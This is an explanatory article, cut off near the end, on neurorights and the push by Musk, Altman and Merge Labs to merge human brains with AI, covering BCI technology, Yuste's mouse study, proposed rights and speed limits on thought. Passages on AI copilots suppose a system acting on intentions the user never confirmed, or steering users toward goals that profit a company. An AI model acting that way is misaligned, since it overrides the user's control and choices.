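# Neuroethicists and neurorights advocates on the risks of merging brains with AI

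## The proposal to merge human brains with AI

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that links brain activity directly to a computer, either through an implant or from outside the skull. BCIs are one kind of neurotechnology, a term for any tool that measures or changes the activity of the nervous system. Nearly everyone who has a BCI implant today is a patient who volunteered for a medical trial, and most are paralysed. Some technology leaders want to use BCIs for much more than medicine. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have both argued that people should merge with AI by linking their brains to it so closely that the two work as one. Otherwise, they say, AI will overtake humanity and push it aside. Some neuroscientists, philosophers and legal scholars reply that such a link could let AI manipulate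 the mind or let companies control it. Some of them want new human rights, called neurorights, to protect the mind.

### How a brain-computer interface works

Noland Arbaugh was the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. An accident at a lake in 2016 left him paralysed from the neck down, and for eight years he operated a screen with a stick held in his mouth. *The Merge*, Vance's profile for LIFE magazine, describes the operation in January 2024. A surgeon in Phoenix removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. Electrodes on the threads lie against the neurons and pick up the electrical pulses the neurons produce when they fire.

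Those pulses go to a decoder, the software (now usually machine learning) that turns recorded brain signals into words, movements or commands. Arbaugh thinks about where he wants the cursor to go, the decoder matches the pattern of firing to that intended movement, and the computer moves the cursor. He sees where it went and corrects it, much as anyone does with a mouse. A decoder can also control a robot arm or, with electrodes in the brain's speech areas, produce words.

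Recording brain activity and inferring something from it is called reading, while stimulating the brain to change its activity is called writing. Writing is older and far more common in medicine. By July 2019, more than 100,000 patients had implants that deliver small electrical pulses to treat Parkinson's disease, depression and other conditions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In rise of brain implants, blurring lines between man, machine?*. These pulses can ease a tremor, but they do not transmit sentences or ideas to the brain. A few devices now both read and write. Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, reports on a stroke patient whose implant, made by the German company Cortec, stimulated his brain to help him recover movement and also let him control a computer. The company believes he is the first person to get both from the same hardware.

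Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, sorts implants into electrodes that penetrate the brain, electrodes that lie on its surface, and devices that sit inside a vein. Implants closer to the neurons pick up a cleaner signal, but they damage more tissue and cause scarring that weakens the signal over the years. They also record from very little of the brain. Aleph estimates in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of it.

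Wearable devices avoid the surgery. The usual one is a cap of electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG), which covers the whole head but gives a blurred picture. Aleph, a company that promotes its own ultrasound scanner, argues that adding sensors would not help much because the blur comes from the way electric fields spread. MRI scanners give a sharper picture from outside the skull, and researchers have used them to reconstruct pictures that a person was looking at, but they are not wearable. Two scientists who build decoders for brain scans told Kozlov (2025) that their methods need the participant's consent and cannot pick out private thoughts, and one of them, Alexander Huth, added, "Nobody has shown you can do that, yet."

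### What implants do for patients in 2026

On November 25, 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the start of LINK, a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. Dent (2026), in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, reports that the patients have ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control voluntary movement. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's work by then, up from 21 in January. The company did not give the size or length of the new trial. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that the FDA approved only the trial and that the implant remains experimental. The implant lets people with severe paralysis operate a computer, but it does not cure them or restore movement,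 sensation or natural speech.

China is further along in one respect, because its regulator approved an implant from the company Neuracle for clinical use in March 2026. Chu's *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* describes the approval as a world first for an invasive BCI. The device reads brain signals and drives an air-powered glove, so that some people with spinal cord injuries in the neck can grasp things again. Doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for it by November, according to 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), a Chinese trade report. The report also counts about 120 people in China who have had a BCI implant for more than a month and still have it. That total combines patients from several teams, so it is little help in comparing any one team with Neuralink. Synchron, an American company whose device goes in through a vein, reported ten patients in late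 2025.

These counts total roughly 160 people, excluding university trials. That is too few to settle whether the implants are safe over a lifetime. Tu found that the published groups are small and sometimes overlap, that long-term follow-up is incomplete, and that researchers have examined few devices after removal. Recorded harms include surgical wounds that heal badly, side effects of stimulation, and the loss of an ability the patient had come to depend on.

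No existing device merges a mind with AI. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", which is true only in the limited sense that machine learning interprets his brain signals. The implant reads intended movement from one small patch of cortex and lets him control a computer. This is an enormous gain for him, but it does not add a second intelligence to his own. To ask a chatbot a question, he spells it out on a screen and reads the answer there, as other users do.

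### The case for merging

Musk set out his reasons in a 2018 television interview, recounted in Axios' *Elon Musk*, and again when Neuralink presented its technology in July 2019. As a chain of premises, the argument goes like this:

1. AI will come to exceed human intelligence by a wide margin.
2. People already think with the help of machines, but the link between person and machine is slow, and the slowness holds them back.
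3. A much faster link, running straight to the brain, would let people keep up with AI.
4. Ordinary people would then have a share in the most powerful intelligence, and governments and large companies would not monopolise it in purely digital form.

Musk treats the first premise as obvious. He illustrated it by saying that gorillas and chimpanzees ended up in small corners of the Earth and in zoos once humans became much smarter than the other primates, and that humans could go the same way. Altman was just as sure in 2017, when he wrote in *The Merge* that superhuman AI is going to happen unless humanity destroys itself first, because sooner or later people build whatever the laws of physics allow.

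The second premise, which is the reason for the brain implant, is that people and computers exchange information too slowly. Musk told Axios that phones, computers and watches already form "a tertiary layer on your cognition", a third layer on top of the brain's own. On that view, people are already partly merged with computers, but typing with their thumbs and reading from a screen slows the exchange. Musk wants much more bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries per second. Altman would like to "think something and have ChatGPT respond to it", as Landymore quotes him in *Sam Altman Funding Biomedical Startup to Read Human Brain Using Sound Waves*. But John Donoghue, a neuroscientist at Brown University who founded an early BCI company, told The Christian Science Monitor that the mouth already works at about the speed of thought, and he doubted that people would carry hardware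 in their heads to deal with a computer 20 percent faster.

Musk argued at the 2019 event that even if AI turns out to be benign, people will be "left behind", but that with a high-bandwidth link "we can actually go along for the ride". A strength of this argument is that it does not depend on AI being hostile, since a friendly AI that did all the thinking would leave people just as far behind. However, "along for the ride" could describe a passenger, so the phrase leaves open who would be in control.

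The fourth step is political. Musk described Neuralink's long-term aim as a symbiosis with AI that would bring about "a sort of democratization of intelligence". This is probably the most attractive part of the case, particularly for people who worry about a handful of companies owning the most capable systems. But it depends on the person with the implant controlling the link, which none of the premises establishes. If a large company makes the implant, updates its software and runs the AI it connects to, a faster link does not obviously take power away from large companies.

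Altman reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that if two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, they will come into conflict, so it is better for humans and AI to become "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He therefore calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he suggests, people will serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade away (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system). Bandwidth matters less to Altman's argument than to Musk's. Altman's depends on shared interests, but the essay gives no reason to expect that connecting a brain to an AI would make either one care about the other.

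Altman's idea of merging is also looser. It could mean putting electrodes in the brain, or everyone becoming very close friends with a chatbot. He thought that the process had already begun by 2017, writing that "Our phones control us and tell us what to do when", that social media feeds determine how people feel, and that search engines decide what they think. He admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. A reader could take this account of machines controlling people as a reason to keep them out of the brain, but Altman took it as a reason for the world to start coordinating early. His language has since softened. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", a line that The Nation (2026) contrasted with his older essay.

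Others have reached the idea independently. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long forecast a merger by 2045, and in September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that plans a BCI without surgery. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that its method involves snorting nanoparticles. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues more reluctantly for merging. It reasons that holding AI back would take unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, so development will probably continue, and that it is then hard to see how people can keep their collective grasp on the world without some fusion of human and machine.

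In 2018, Elon Musk guessed that a symbiosis between human brains and AI was "probably on the order of a decade" away. Eight years later, Neuralink's implant lets users move a computer cursor but has not achieved that symbiosis.

### Merge Labs

The newest attempt to merge brains with AI comes from Merge Labs, a research company that Altman co-founded in a personal capacity. It launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video-game executive Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. TechInformed gives its reported value as roughly $850 million. Neuralink is much larger, having raised $650 million in 2025 at a valuation of $9 billion, according to Farahany's *The Tech Titans Are Coming for Your Brain* (2025).

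OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), a short announcement, explains why the company invested. OpenAI argued that computing advances whenever people gain "a more direct way to express intent", and that BCIs will let anyone interact with AI seamlessly. The announcement does not mention Musk's argument that the human species is under threat. OpenAI's plan is for AI to speed up the research and also to run within the product as an operating system that can "interpret intent" from weak and noisy signals and adapt to each user. Such a system resembles an AI copilot, which helps a BCI user by guessing the intended goal and completing or correcting the action. More of the final action has to come from the AI's guess when the signal is weaker.

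Merge Labs wants to replace electrodes with ultrasound. More blood flows to active neurons, and sound waves bounce off the moving blood cells, so a computer can use the echoes to map which areas are active. Electrodes go a few millimetres deep and detect only what is near them, whereas ultrasound reaches many centimetres, across almost the whole brain. But blood flow reflects neural activity indirectly and with a delay, which makes it too slow for reading a patient's intentions in real time, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, which summarises a report in Nature. The company plans to put specially designed proteins into neurons so that their activity shows up better on ultrasound, but it has not said how it would deliver them. Gene therapy is the likely route, but no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a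 dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

Ultrasound can also write to the brain: several beams focused on one point change the pressure around the cells there and alter how often they fire. *Altman's rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams* (Buntz, 2025), an early account, suggested a "read-only" device, but Merge Labs' launch statement, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026), refers to technologies that "transmit and receive information". A device that writes as well as reads could change what is in a mind, not only expose it.

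Most of the necessary technology does not yet exist in usable form, and Alex Blania, another co-founder, told Core Memory that developing it will probably take many years. The first device might rest on the dura, the membrane around the brain, and a fully external one may follow. The company will begin with patients, as its rivals did, but it does not plan to stop with them. Its co-founder Sumner Norman holds that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", and that tools that restore a lost ability will later give new ones to anybody who wants them. In 2019 Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered deep-brain stimulation for depression, asked The Christian Science Monitor why people were discussing enhancement of the healthy when so many of the ill could not get proper mental-health care.

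In 2017, a group led by Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, called for ethics rules to protect privacy and free will as BCIs and AI converge. Engineering Evil reproduced the warning in *Experts call for ethics rules to protect privacy, free will* (2017). The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that a person who merged with AI would still be the same person. Nita Farahany, a legal scholar, objects that technology companies are competing for access to the brain while the US government loosens its oversight of them. The group that advises the European Commission on ethics addressed the subject in September 2026 in Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*.

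## What Yuste and other neuroethicists fear, and the rights they propose

Rafael Yuste traces his alarm to an experiment in his own laboratory. His team used lasers to activate chosen neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, which processes sight, and the mouse behaved as though it had seen an image that was not there. In Coda Story's *Who owns the rights to your brain?*, Yuste recalls being ecstatic in the lab, then going home, realising that people would one day be able to do this to other people, and lying awake all night. In Falling Walls' *Rafael Yuste's Mission to Safeguard Neurorights in the Age of Neurotechnology* (2024), he dates this "Oppenheimer moment" to 2014. He told The Japan Times (2021) that his team had controlled the animal "as if it were a puppet" and could do the same to a human tomorrow "for sure". La Voz de Galicia (2025) quoted him making the same forecast in almost the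 same words.

### The mouse experiment

The published study is more modest than the puppet comparison suggests. Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, trained thirsty mice to lick a spout when moving stripes appeared on a screen, and to hold back when the stripes ran at right angles to the first set. Each mouse's score was the percentage of "lick" trials on which it licked minus the percentage of "don't lick" trials on which it licked, so a mouse that always licked would score zero. After about ten days of training, the mice averaged 97%.

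The researchers had injected viruses that made neurons in the visual cortex produce two extra proteins. One glows when the neuron is active, so a microscope can record the activity through a thinned patch of skull. The other makes the neuron fire when a laser hits it. In the recordings, the researchers found a group of about 14 neurons that tended to fire together when the "lick" stripes appeared. They then used a statistical model to identify the neurons most likely to set off the rest of the group.

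When the team activated unrelated neurons while the stripes were on screen, the mice did worse. When the stripes were faint and the team activated two of the well-chosen neurons, the average score rose from 58% to 83%. Yuste was alarmed by the result with a blank grey screen. Activating two neurons sometimes set off the whole group, and the mouse licked even though there were no stripes. The whole group fired in only about 5% of attempts, and in those the mice scored 71%, against 18% when only part of the group fired. Six mice took part.

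Activating the cells worked about one time in twenty. The result is still striking because it shows that activity in a few cells can substitute for a picture. *Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception* (2019), published in Science a month later, similarly reports that activating selected cells led animals to make the visual choice they had learned.

This is a long way from controlling a person. The method needs genetically altered neurons and a laser with a clear view of them. It triggered a habit that the researchers had spent days teaching the mouse, and did not give it a new belief or desire. The researchers could find the right neurons only by first watching them respond to real stripes. A mouse also can't report what it saw, so the claim that it hallucinated is an interpretation of its licking. *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural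 activity during behavior* warns that the effects of such stimulation can fade over repeated trials, or even reverse depending on the animal's state. Luis Carrillo-Reid, who led the mouse study, said in Columbia Data Science Institute's *In New Study, DSI Researchers Controlled Behavior in a Mouse's Brain* that the team was "still far from" treating patients this way. The experiment gives good reason to worry about devices that write to the brain, but very little evidence of when they could do this to people.

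### The 2017 commentary

In May 2017, Yuste brought neuroscientists, doctors, ethicists and AI engineers to Columbia for a three-day workshop. Some came from Google and from Kernel, a neurotechnology start-up. The participants became the Morningside Group, and Nature published their commentary, *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017), that November. Yuste wrote it with Sara Goering, a philosopher at the University of Washington, and 25 others.

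It opens with an invented case in which a paralysed man controls a robotic arm through a chip in his brain. One day, while he is annoyed with the research team, the robotic hand crushes a cup and hurts an assistant. He apologises for what he says must have been a malfunction, but wonders whether his frustration had something to do with it. The decoder may have acted on a feeling that he would have kept in check.

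The commentary raises four concerns, beginning with privacy and consent. Typing patterns can already reveal early signs of Parkinson's disease, and Yuste and Goering expect advertisers and insurers to learn far more from neural data, meaning measurements of the nervous system. They propose that devices share nothing unless the user opts in after learning who will use the data, for what purpose and for how long. But they recognise that consent is not enough, because if many people share their data, companies can combine it with search histories and fitness records to draw fairly good conclusions about people who refused. They therefore want strict limits on selling neural data and on paying people to have activity written into their brains, perhaps modelled on the 1984 US law against selling organs. They also recommend training software on the user's own device, so that the raw data never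 leaves it.

In *Novel Neurorights* (2022), Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar in Hamburg, calls the comparison of brain data with organs absurd because data, unlike a kidney, can be copied. He asks why a company should not buy brain data from willing customers to improve a brain-controlled game. This is a fair objection to the analogy, but it does not answer the point about people who never agreed to share anything, which is the better argument for regulating sales.

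On agency and identity, the commentary cites a patient who had used a brain stimulator for depression for seven years. He told a focus group that he had begun to wonder about the way he behaved with other people. When he said something that later struck him as inappropriate, he could not tell whether it came from the device, the depression or something deeper in himself. "It blurs to the point where I'm not sure...frankly, who I am," he said. This one account does not show that the stimulator changed his character, since a long depression might produce the same doubt.

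Yuste and Goering think AI could make this kind of doubt more common. If machine learning speeds up the step from intention to action with an "auto-complete" or "auto-correct" function, people may struggle to claim some of their actions as their own. Phone users can see a wrong word before they send the message, but a robotic hand may already have moved by the time its user notices the wrong grasp.

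They propose treating identity and agency as basic human rights and adding them to international treaties. Because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is not legally binding, they also want a convention that lists prohibited uses of neurotechnology and AI, and a United Nations group to check whether states comply. A simpler proposal is for consent forms to warn patients about possible effects on mood, personality and sense of self, as well as the risks of surgery.

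Augmentation means using neurotechnology to extend a person's abilities. Musk wants a link to AI so that people can keep up, but Yuste and Goering see the pressure to keep up as a danger in itself, because it could change what society regards as normal and lead to discrimination. They also fear an arms race, having heard staff at two US defence and intelligence research agencies discuss giving soldiers and analysts enhanced mental abilities. They want national and international limits on which enhancements are allowed and where, and strict regulation of military use. They do not call for outright bans, which they think could drive the technology underground. They do not say where the limits should lie, and they admit that any line will be blurry.

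The concern about bias is less specific to the brain. The commentary's examples are Google's advertising system, which showed women lower-paid jobs than men, and crime-prediction software that wrongly rated black defendants as more likely to reoffend than white defendants with similar records. It gives no example from a neural device. It recommends making countermeasures against bias standard in machine learning and involving likely users, especially those from marginalised groups, in the design of devices.

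### Would the person survive a merger?

In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, the philosopher Susan Schneider asks whether someone who merged with AI would still exist. Nobody knows whether AI can be conscious. One of her arguments is that if it cannot, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness with chips would end a person's conscious life, even if the body went on talking and acting as before.

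Schneider's argument about identity does not depend on it. It can be set out as follows:

1. A person survives a change only if whatever is essential to that person survives it.
2. Many advocates of merging, including Ray Kurzweil, think the essential thing is a pattern, meaning the way a person's memories, senses and reasoning are organised. A pattern could in principle run on a computer.
3. But a pattern can be copied. If a machine scanned someone's brain and built a duplicate, both would have the same pattern.
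4. They would still be two people, just as identical twins are.
5. So having the same pattern is not enough to be the same person. Someone who replaces much of their brain with AI, trusting that the pattern will carry them across, may in fact die and leave a successor behind.

Schneider illustrates the problem with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has a brain tumour, pays to have his mind transferred to an android. He lies in the scanner expecting to wake up in the new body, but when the doctor tells him he can come out, he is still in his original body and still has the tumour.

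A defender of merging can reply that the change would be gradual. Kurzweil points out that the body constantly replaces its material. Neurons are long-lived, but by his account even they exchange all their molecules within a month. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. If people survive this turnover, perhaps they would also survive having their neurons replaced with chips one at a time.

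The copying problem does not arise in gradual replacement, because there is only ever one person, who follows a single continuous path through space and time. Schneider considers adding this continuity condition to the pattern view and finds that it rules out uploading a mind to a computer. It does not rule out slow replacement, so the fifth step goes further than the first four support. But the stream analogy is also imperfect, because a stream's water changes while its pattern stays the same, whereas a merger with AI is meant to change the pattern by adding abilities the person never had. Whether a person survives may depend on how much the pattern changes, and neither side says how much is too much. The question does not yet arise for patients like Noland Arbaugh, whose implant replaces no part of his brain.

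### The Neurorights Foundation

After the workshop, Yuste's campaign became an initiative at Columbia in 2019 and an international network in March 2020. He founded the Neurorights Foundation with Jared Genser, a human rights lawyer, and Jamie Daves, a technology investor, according to the Foundation's *Meet our people*. Falling Walls dates the founding to 2022, but the Foundation's own timeline places it before Chile's constitutional amendment of 2021. The Foundation's *Academic Supporters* lists Goering as a backer.

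Genser's fears go further than those in the 2017 commentary. He told Coda Story that a wearable cap might be able to torture someone at the flip of a switch, and that this could make physical torture unnecessary within a few years. He gave no evidence for that timeline. Yuste does not oppose merging brains with AI, but he wants rules in place before it happens. In the same interview, he predicted that people will become "hybrid", with connected devices doing part of their thinking, and that they will search their memories much as they now search the web.

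The Neurorights Foundation promotes five rights:

1. Mental privacy: people can keep data about their mental activity from unwanted disclosure.
2. Personal identity: people can control their mental integrity and sense of self.
3. Free will: people have freedom of thought and can choose their own actions.
4. Fair access to mental augmentation: guidelines ensure that the benefits of neurotechnology are shared justly.
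5. Protection from bias: people have protection from biases that technology introduces or amplifies.

The Foundation is also drafting a "Technocratic Oath" for people who develop neurotechnology, modelled on the one doctors take. It now says it wants to clarify existing human rights and is not asking for new ones, though Yuste still spoke of "new human rights" to Falling Walls in 2024.

### Competing lists of rights

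Ienca and Andorno published a second list in the same year as the commentary. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017) proposes rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Their list does not cover fair access or algorithmic bias, but it is more precise about what would count as a violation.

Their right to mental privacy covers both brain signals and the data that devices record from them. People cannot filter their brain signals the way they choose what to put in an email, and a headset might record signals they are not aware of producing. To violate the right to mental integrity, someone must directly access and manipulate a person's neural signals without informed consent and cause physical or psychological harm.

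*Neurorights* describes psychological continuity as a right that protects personal identity and the coherence of a person's mental life. It can also protect a person's bond with a device. *Consent in flux* reports Cassinadri and Ienca's argument that removing a BCI against the user's will would violate this right, because the device has become part of how that person thinks.

The harm condition limits what Ienca and Andorno's right to mental integrity covers. If someone did to a person what Yuste's team did to the mice, and the victim saw some stripes and took a drink of water, the manipulation would be direct and unauthorised but not obviously harmful. Unless a false perception counts as psychological harm in itself, the right to mental integrity would not cover it. The Foundation's right to free will could cover it, because that right has no harm condition.

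Nita Farahany, a legal scholar, bases her whole approach on cognitive liberty, the right to decide about one's own brain and mind. The idea, which *On Neurorights* traces to the early 2000s, is older than any of these lists. Ienca and Andorno use only its defensive part, the right to refuse coercive neurotechnology. Farahany told the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences that cognitive liberty also includes a right to access one's own brain activity, to enhance or change it, and "even to diminish it".

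This leads to a disagreement about merging. On Farahany's view, a healthy adult has a right to link their brain to an AI. Under the 2017 commentary's proposals, governments could decide which enhancements to permit, and the Foundation's fourth right concerns sharing the benefits fairly, not a right to enhance oneself. Much depends on how far one person's choice puts pressure on others. If people who refuse an implant lose their jobs to people who accept one, the decision is no longer purely private, and there is a case for limits. If the pressure is slight, limits look more like government interference in adults' decisions about their own brains.

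In proto.life's *Social Media, Artificial Intelligence, and the Battle for Your Brain* (2023), Farahany also argues that neurotechnology, generative AI and social media raise common problems and need a common approach, so she rejects regulating neurotechnology on its own. This fits her starting point, control over one's own mind, because losing that control matters about as much whether the cause is an implant or a news feed.

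### What would violate a right to free will?

Yuste told Coda Story that the right to free will is meant to prevent "what we did to those mice". The legal right must also cover much less obvious cases. An earlier version promised people "ultimate control over their own decision making", free from "unknown manipulation" by neurotechnology. Bublitz objects that philosophers have argued for centuries about whether anyone has ultimate control, since every decision either has causes that reach back before the person was born or depends partly on chance, and courts should not have to settle that debate.

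Muñoz, Bernácer and Güell (2023), in *A Conceptual Framework to Safeguard the Neuroright to Personal Autonomy*, raise another problem, taken from the philosopher Galen Strawson. People's choices depend on what they are like. To be ultimately responsible for a choice, they would have to have chosen to be that way, for reasons they had also chosen, and so on without end. The Neurorights Foundation's current wording no longer includes "ultimate control", and another of its pages calls the right "Agency". The Foundation doesn't specify in either version what would violate the right.

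Bublitz thinks a right against manipulation would be more useful, but it would need a theory of which influences are acceptable, because friends, teachers and advertisers influence people's decisions too. Muñoz and colleagues come closer to a test that a court could apply. They would replace the right to free will with a right to personal autonomy. A person keeps that autonomy if they authorised the intervention and were fully informed about how it might affect their behaviour.

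Doing to a person, without permission, what the team did to the mice would clearly fail this test. The man with the robotic hand volunteered, so the answer in his case depends on whether the researchers had told him that his anger might affect the hand. Muñoz and colleagues also imagine a football player who stimulates his own brain to become more aggressive and then fatally injures an opponent. If he knew the risk, nobody has violated his autonomy, however bad the result.

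Auto-complete is harder because a user may agree to let an AI help and then not notice when it changes a particular action. The software may also keep learning after the user signs the consent form, so nobody can list everything it might do. Under a strict reading of "fully informed", almost any device that learns would violate the right, but a loose reading could allow almost anything once the user has signed. A better test might be whether the user can see what the AI is about to do and stop it in time.

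## Would a brain link put people in control, or AI and companies?

Musk's case for merging with AI works only if a faster link to a computer makes people themselves faster, and if they stay in charge of the link instead of handing control to the AI or the company that runs it. Researchers have now measured parts of both conditions.

### Would a faster link make people faster?

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In Twenty Questions, twenty well-chosen questions yield 20 bits, enough to pick out one thing from about a million (2²⁰). A player who took a few seconds to think of that thing was thinking at 10 bits per second or less.

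Their main example is a fast typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute, which is 2 words per second. A letter picked at random from the alphabet would carry 4.7 bits. But English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter, so each one carries only about 1 bit. With five characters to a word, the sum is:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

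How hard the typist hits each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

Musk blames the fingers for this slowness. Zheng and Meister counter with the example of blindfolded speedcubing, in which a contestant studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied his cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, while barely using his hands. The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate, as rates for other tasks range from about 5 for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects. All of these rates are far below the roughly one billion bits per second that the eye takes in.

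If the limit lies in the brain, a faster link will not remove it. Zimmer (2024) reports that the average volunteer in a large Finnish study typed 51 words per minute, or about 4 bits per second by the same calculation. A perfect link that raised this person to 10 bits per second would make them a little over twice as fast, and reading aloud at a comfortable pace already gives 13. Doubling a person's speed would do little to help them keep up with an AI that can work thousands of times faster. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could just use a telephone instead of a brain link, and they call the feeling that the mind is much richer than anything it can express "the Musk illusion".

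The BCIs that Zheng and Meister discuss are slower than 10 bits per second. They calculate that an implant that decodes imagined handwriting at 90 characters per minute transmits 1.5 bits per second. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, the BCI reached less than half a bit per second and the mouse about five. In *Think Fast*, the implant maker Paradromics reports more than 200 bits per second for its own device. That figure measures how fast the device can transmit information and does not show that a person can decide what to say or do at that speed. For someone who can neither type nor speak, even 1.5 bits per second is a very large gain. Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second is therefore a problem for merging and much less of one for medicine, although they point out that most paralysed people can speak and could dictate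 instead.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in Zimmer's article that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for keeping up with AI.

Matt Angle works for Paradromics, which has an obvious interest in the answer. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle accepts that people decide slowly but argues that they still want links that carry a lot of data. A blind person who wants to see their children's faces again, for example, will not be satisfied with a computer that describes them. Angle also points out that an implant may need many electrodes to recover a short message from noisy brain activity, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture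 to read a number plate, even though the number itself takes very little data to send. Both points are good reasons to build better implants, but neither shows that people would think faster with one.

The best remaining defense of Musk's argument is that the brain may produce plans or ideas much faster than the body can express them. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, leaves this open because all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and tools. Jiang expects large early gains as BCIs bypass damaged nerves and reduce effort, then much smaller ones. After a certain point, the delay comes from the user, who has to form an intention, choose it over the alternatives and confirm it. An AI could save time by skipping the confirmation, but then it would be acting on something the user had not yet decided to say.

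### Who moves the robot arm?

A slow user can still get a lot done if an AI fills in the details. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested this with an AI copilot and a cap of scalp electrodes, which required no surgery. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes four participants, one paralysed from the waist down. In one task, they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for half a second. In the other, they used a robot arm to move four blocks across a table.

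All four participants were significantly faster with the AI copilot. The paralysed man could move the blocks only with its help, and took about six and a half minutes. His cursor control was also almost four times better with the copilot, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025).

The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) reports weaker results. When the paralysed man had to move a single block to a single target, he succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it. Two other volunteers, whose legs were paralysed, tried the system for a day, but the decoder could not read their attempted leg movements well enough to continue. A BCI might still work for them, since the team did not look for other movements that might have given a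 clearer signal.

According to the supplement, a camera and object-recognition software found the blocks and the crosses that marked the targets. The participant steered the arm, which picked up a block automatically once it came within 2.54 centimetres of the block's centre. It put the block down in the same way near a cross. So the participant chose the block, while the software decided exactly when and how to grasp it.

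Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, wrote that the AI copilot helps "without taking control away from the user". Angle thinks that letting a copilot do most of a movement comes "at the cost of agency" and is acceptable only until implants improve. They are making different comparisons. The copilot gives a paralysed person more control than waiting for a caregiver does, but less than moving their own arm would. The paralysed man could not move the blocks without it, so the caregiver is the fairer comparison for him.

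A healthy person, by contrast, would be giving up control they already had. The experiment also made sharing control easy. The researchers told participants which block to move, so the AI never had to guess an unstated wish, and it had only blocks and crosses to choose from. Even so, in one trial with an earlier version of the software, the arm failed to pick up the correct block and took a wrong one. This is a harmless case of the "auto-complete" problem that Yuste and Goering feared, and a user moving blocks on a table can correct the mistake.

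In a kitchen or on the internet, the software would have to select which goals to offer. A company could favour goals that make it money, and a user with a weak signal might accept the nearest suggestion because correcting it takes so much effort. UCLA's experiment gives no evidence that this has happened, but it shows that the copilot helps most when the user's signal is weak, which is also when the user would find it hardest to overrule.

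### Can a decoder pick up private thoughts?

Paralysed people who use speech implants usually have to try to speak aloud, which is tiring. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, tested whether inner speech, the silent voice in a person's head, would work instead. The Stanford-led team studied four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, three with ALS and one who had had a stroke. Inner speech produced much the same patterns of brain activity as attempted speech, but weaker.

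Three of them imagined saying sentences while a decoder put the words on a screen in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong, depending on the person. Two of them also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the error rate ranged from 26% to 54%. All three preferred inner speech because it took less effort, so they benefited from the decoder's ability to read it.

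The researchers also looked for inner speech they had not asked for. One participant memorised three arrows in order and then moved a joystick in those directions. The decoder could pick out the directions from activity in a speech area of her brain, probably because she was repeating "up, right, up" to herself. When the researchers told her to remember the arrows as a picture instead, the signal weakened. Two other participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoder's numbers tended to rise as they counted.

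The decoder did much worse with open-ended thought. When Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think about something like a favourite film quote, it produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but the sentences were mostly gibberish. The researchers say that better recording might make it possible to decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought, but that some people may not think in words.

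The team tested two safeguards:

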